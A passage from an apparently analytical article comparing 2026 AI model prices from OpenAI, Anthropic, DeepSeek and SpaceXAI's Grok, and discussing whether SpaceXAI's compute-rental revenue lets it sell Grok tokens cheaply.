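That would cover Terra's 20% cut but not Luna's 80%. OpenAI also mentioned better routing of requests and years of earlier improvements, without giving numbers. Luna may have had a wide profit margin at launch, or OpenAI may have accepted a thin one. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that the company again gave technical reasons for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, this time improvements to caching and inference (running a finished model).

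Efficiency allowed OpenAI to charge less, and customers and competitors gave it reasons to. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* reports that customers had come to care much more about price, partly because newer models use so many tokens on long agent tasks. It also reports pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, an example of that pressure, costs $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output, and Willison thought it might be the best value available. On an Artificial Analysis chart he shows, it scored 50 at about 2.8 cents per task. GPT-5.6 Luna had scored 51 at 21 cents in July, and an 80% cut would bring that to about 4 cents. Grok 4.5 scored a few points higher than either, at 31 cents. Luna's new price makes sense as a response to models like DeepSeek's, and it is far lower than OpenAI would have needed to compete with Grok 4.5.

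It is unclear whether Grok 4.5 influenced these price changes. The timing makes it possible, since OpenAI cut the price of Terra, the GPT-5.6 model closest to Grok 4.5 in score, three weeks after Grok 4.5 came out, and Sol's promotion began nine days after the release of Grok 4.6. But all of these companies release something every few weeks, so some dates will fall close together by chance. Neither OpenAI's announcement of the July cuts nor Axios' report on them mentions Grok.

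The prices suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI were mainly watching each other's prices. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same input and output rates as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Sol the same as Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6 Luna the same as Haiku 5.5 on shorter prompts. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted in September that OpenAI's new flagship cost exactly as much as Fable 5 and 5.1. Both companies then priced the successors to those models at 80% of the old rate. Neither company has matched Grok's $6 for output on a mid-sized model. Anthropic's price list gives no reasons for its cuts, so its motives are even less clear than OpenAI's.

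### Can SpaceXAI afford to charge $2 and $6?

SpaceXAI doesn't publish what it costs to serve Grok, so outsiders can't tell whether the price covers it. The company could be making money on every token it sells even though PitchBook estimates that its AI business loses more than $6 billion a year, because that loss includes training and data centers.

SpaceXAI also rents out computing power, which Forkast reports brings in over 95% of its revenue. Google reportedly pays $920 million a month under a contract that runs to June 2029, and Anthropic pays about $1.25 billion a month, for a total of about $26 billion a year. Forkast is a weak source for this. It credits the article to a "Forkast mind", apparently an AI writer, and the article wrongly claims that no independent evaluation of Grok 4.5 existed, though Artificial Analysis had published one on release day.

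If the figures are roughly right, SpaceXAI could sell Grok at a loss for a long time, partly by using the rent it collects from Anthropic, whose prices it undercuts. To earn as much from Grok 4.5 as it does from that rent, it would have to sell about 1.5 billion standard agent jobs a month. But offering cheap tokens also means giving up rental income, because SpaceXAI can't rent out the chips it uses to serve Grok.

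SpaceXAI's prices suggest that it is under some cost pressure. Grok 4.7 costs the same as Grok 4.6 but has a larger base model, and larger models usually need more computing power per token. Unless SpaceXAI has made serving more efficient, it earns less on each token. Its only price change between models since July raised cached input, the type of token that agents use most, from $0.30 to $0.50. Only Grok 4.5 and older models still have the lower cached rates, and SpaceXAI could end Grok 4.5's rate by withdrawing the model.
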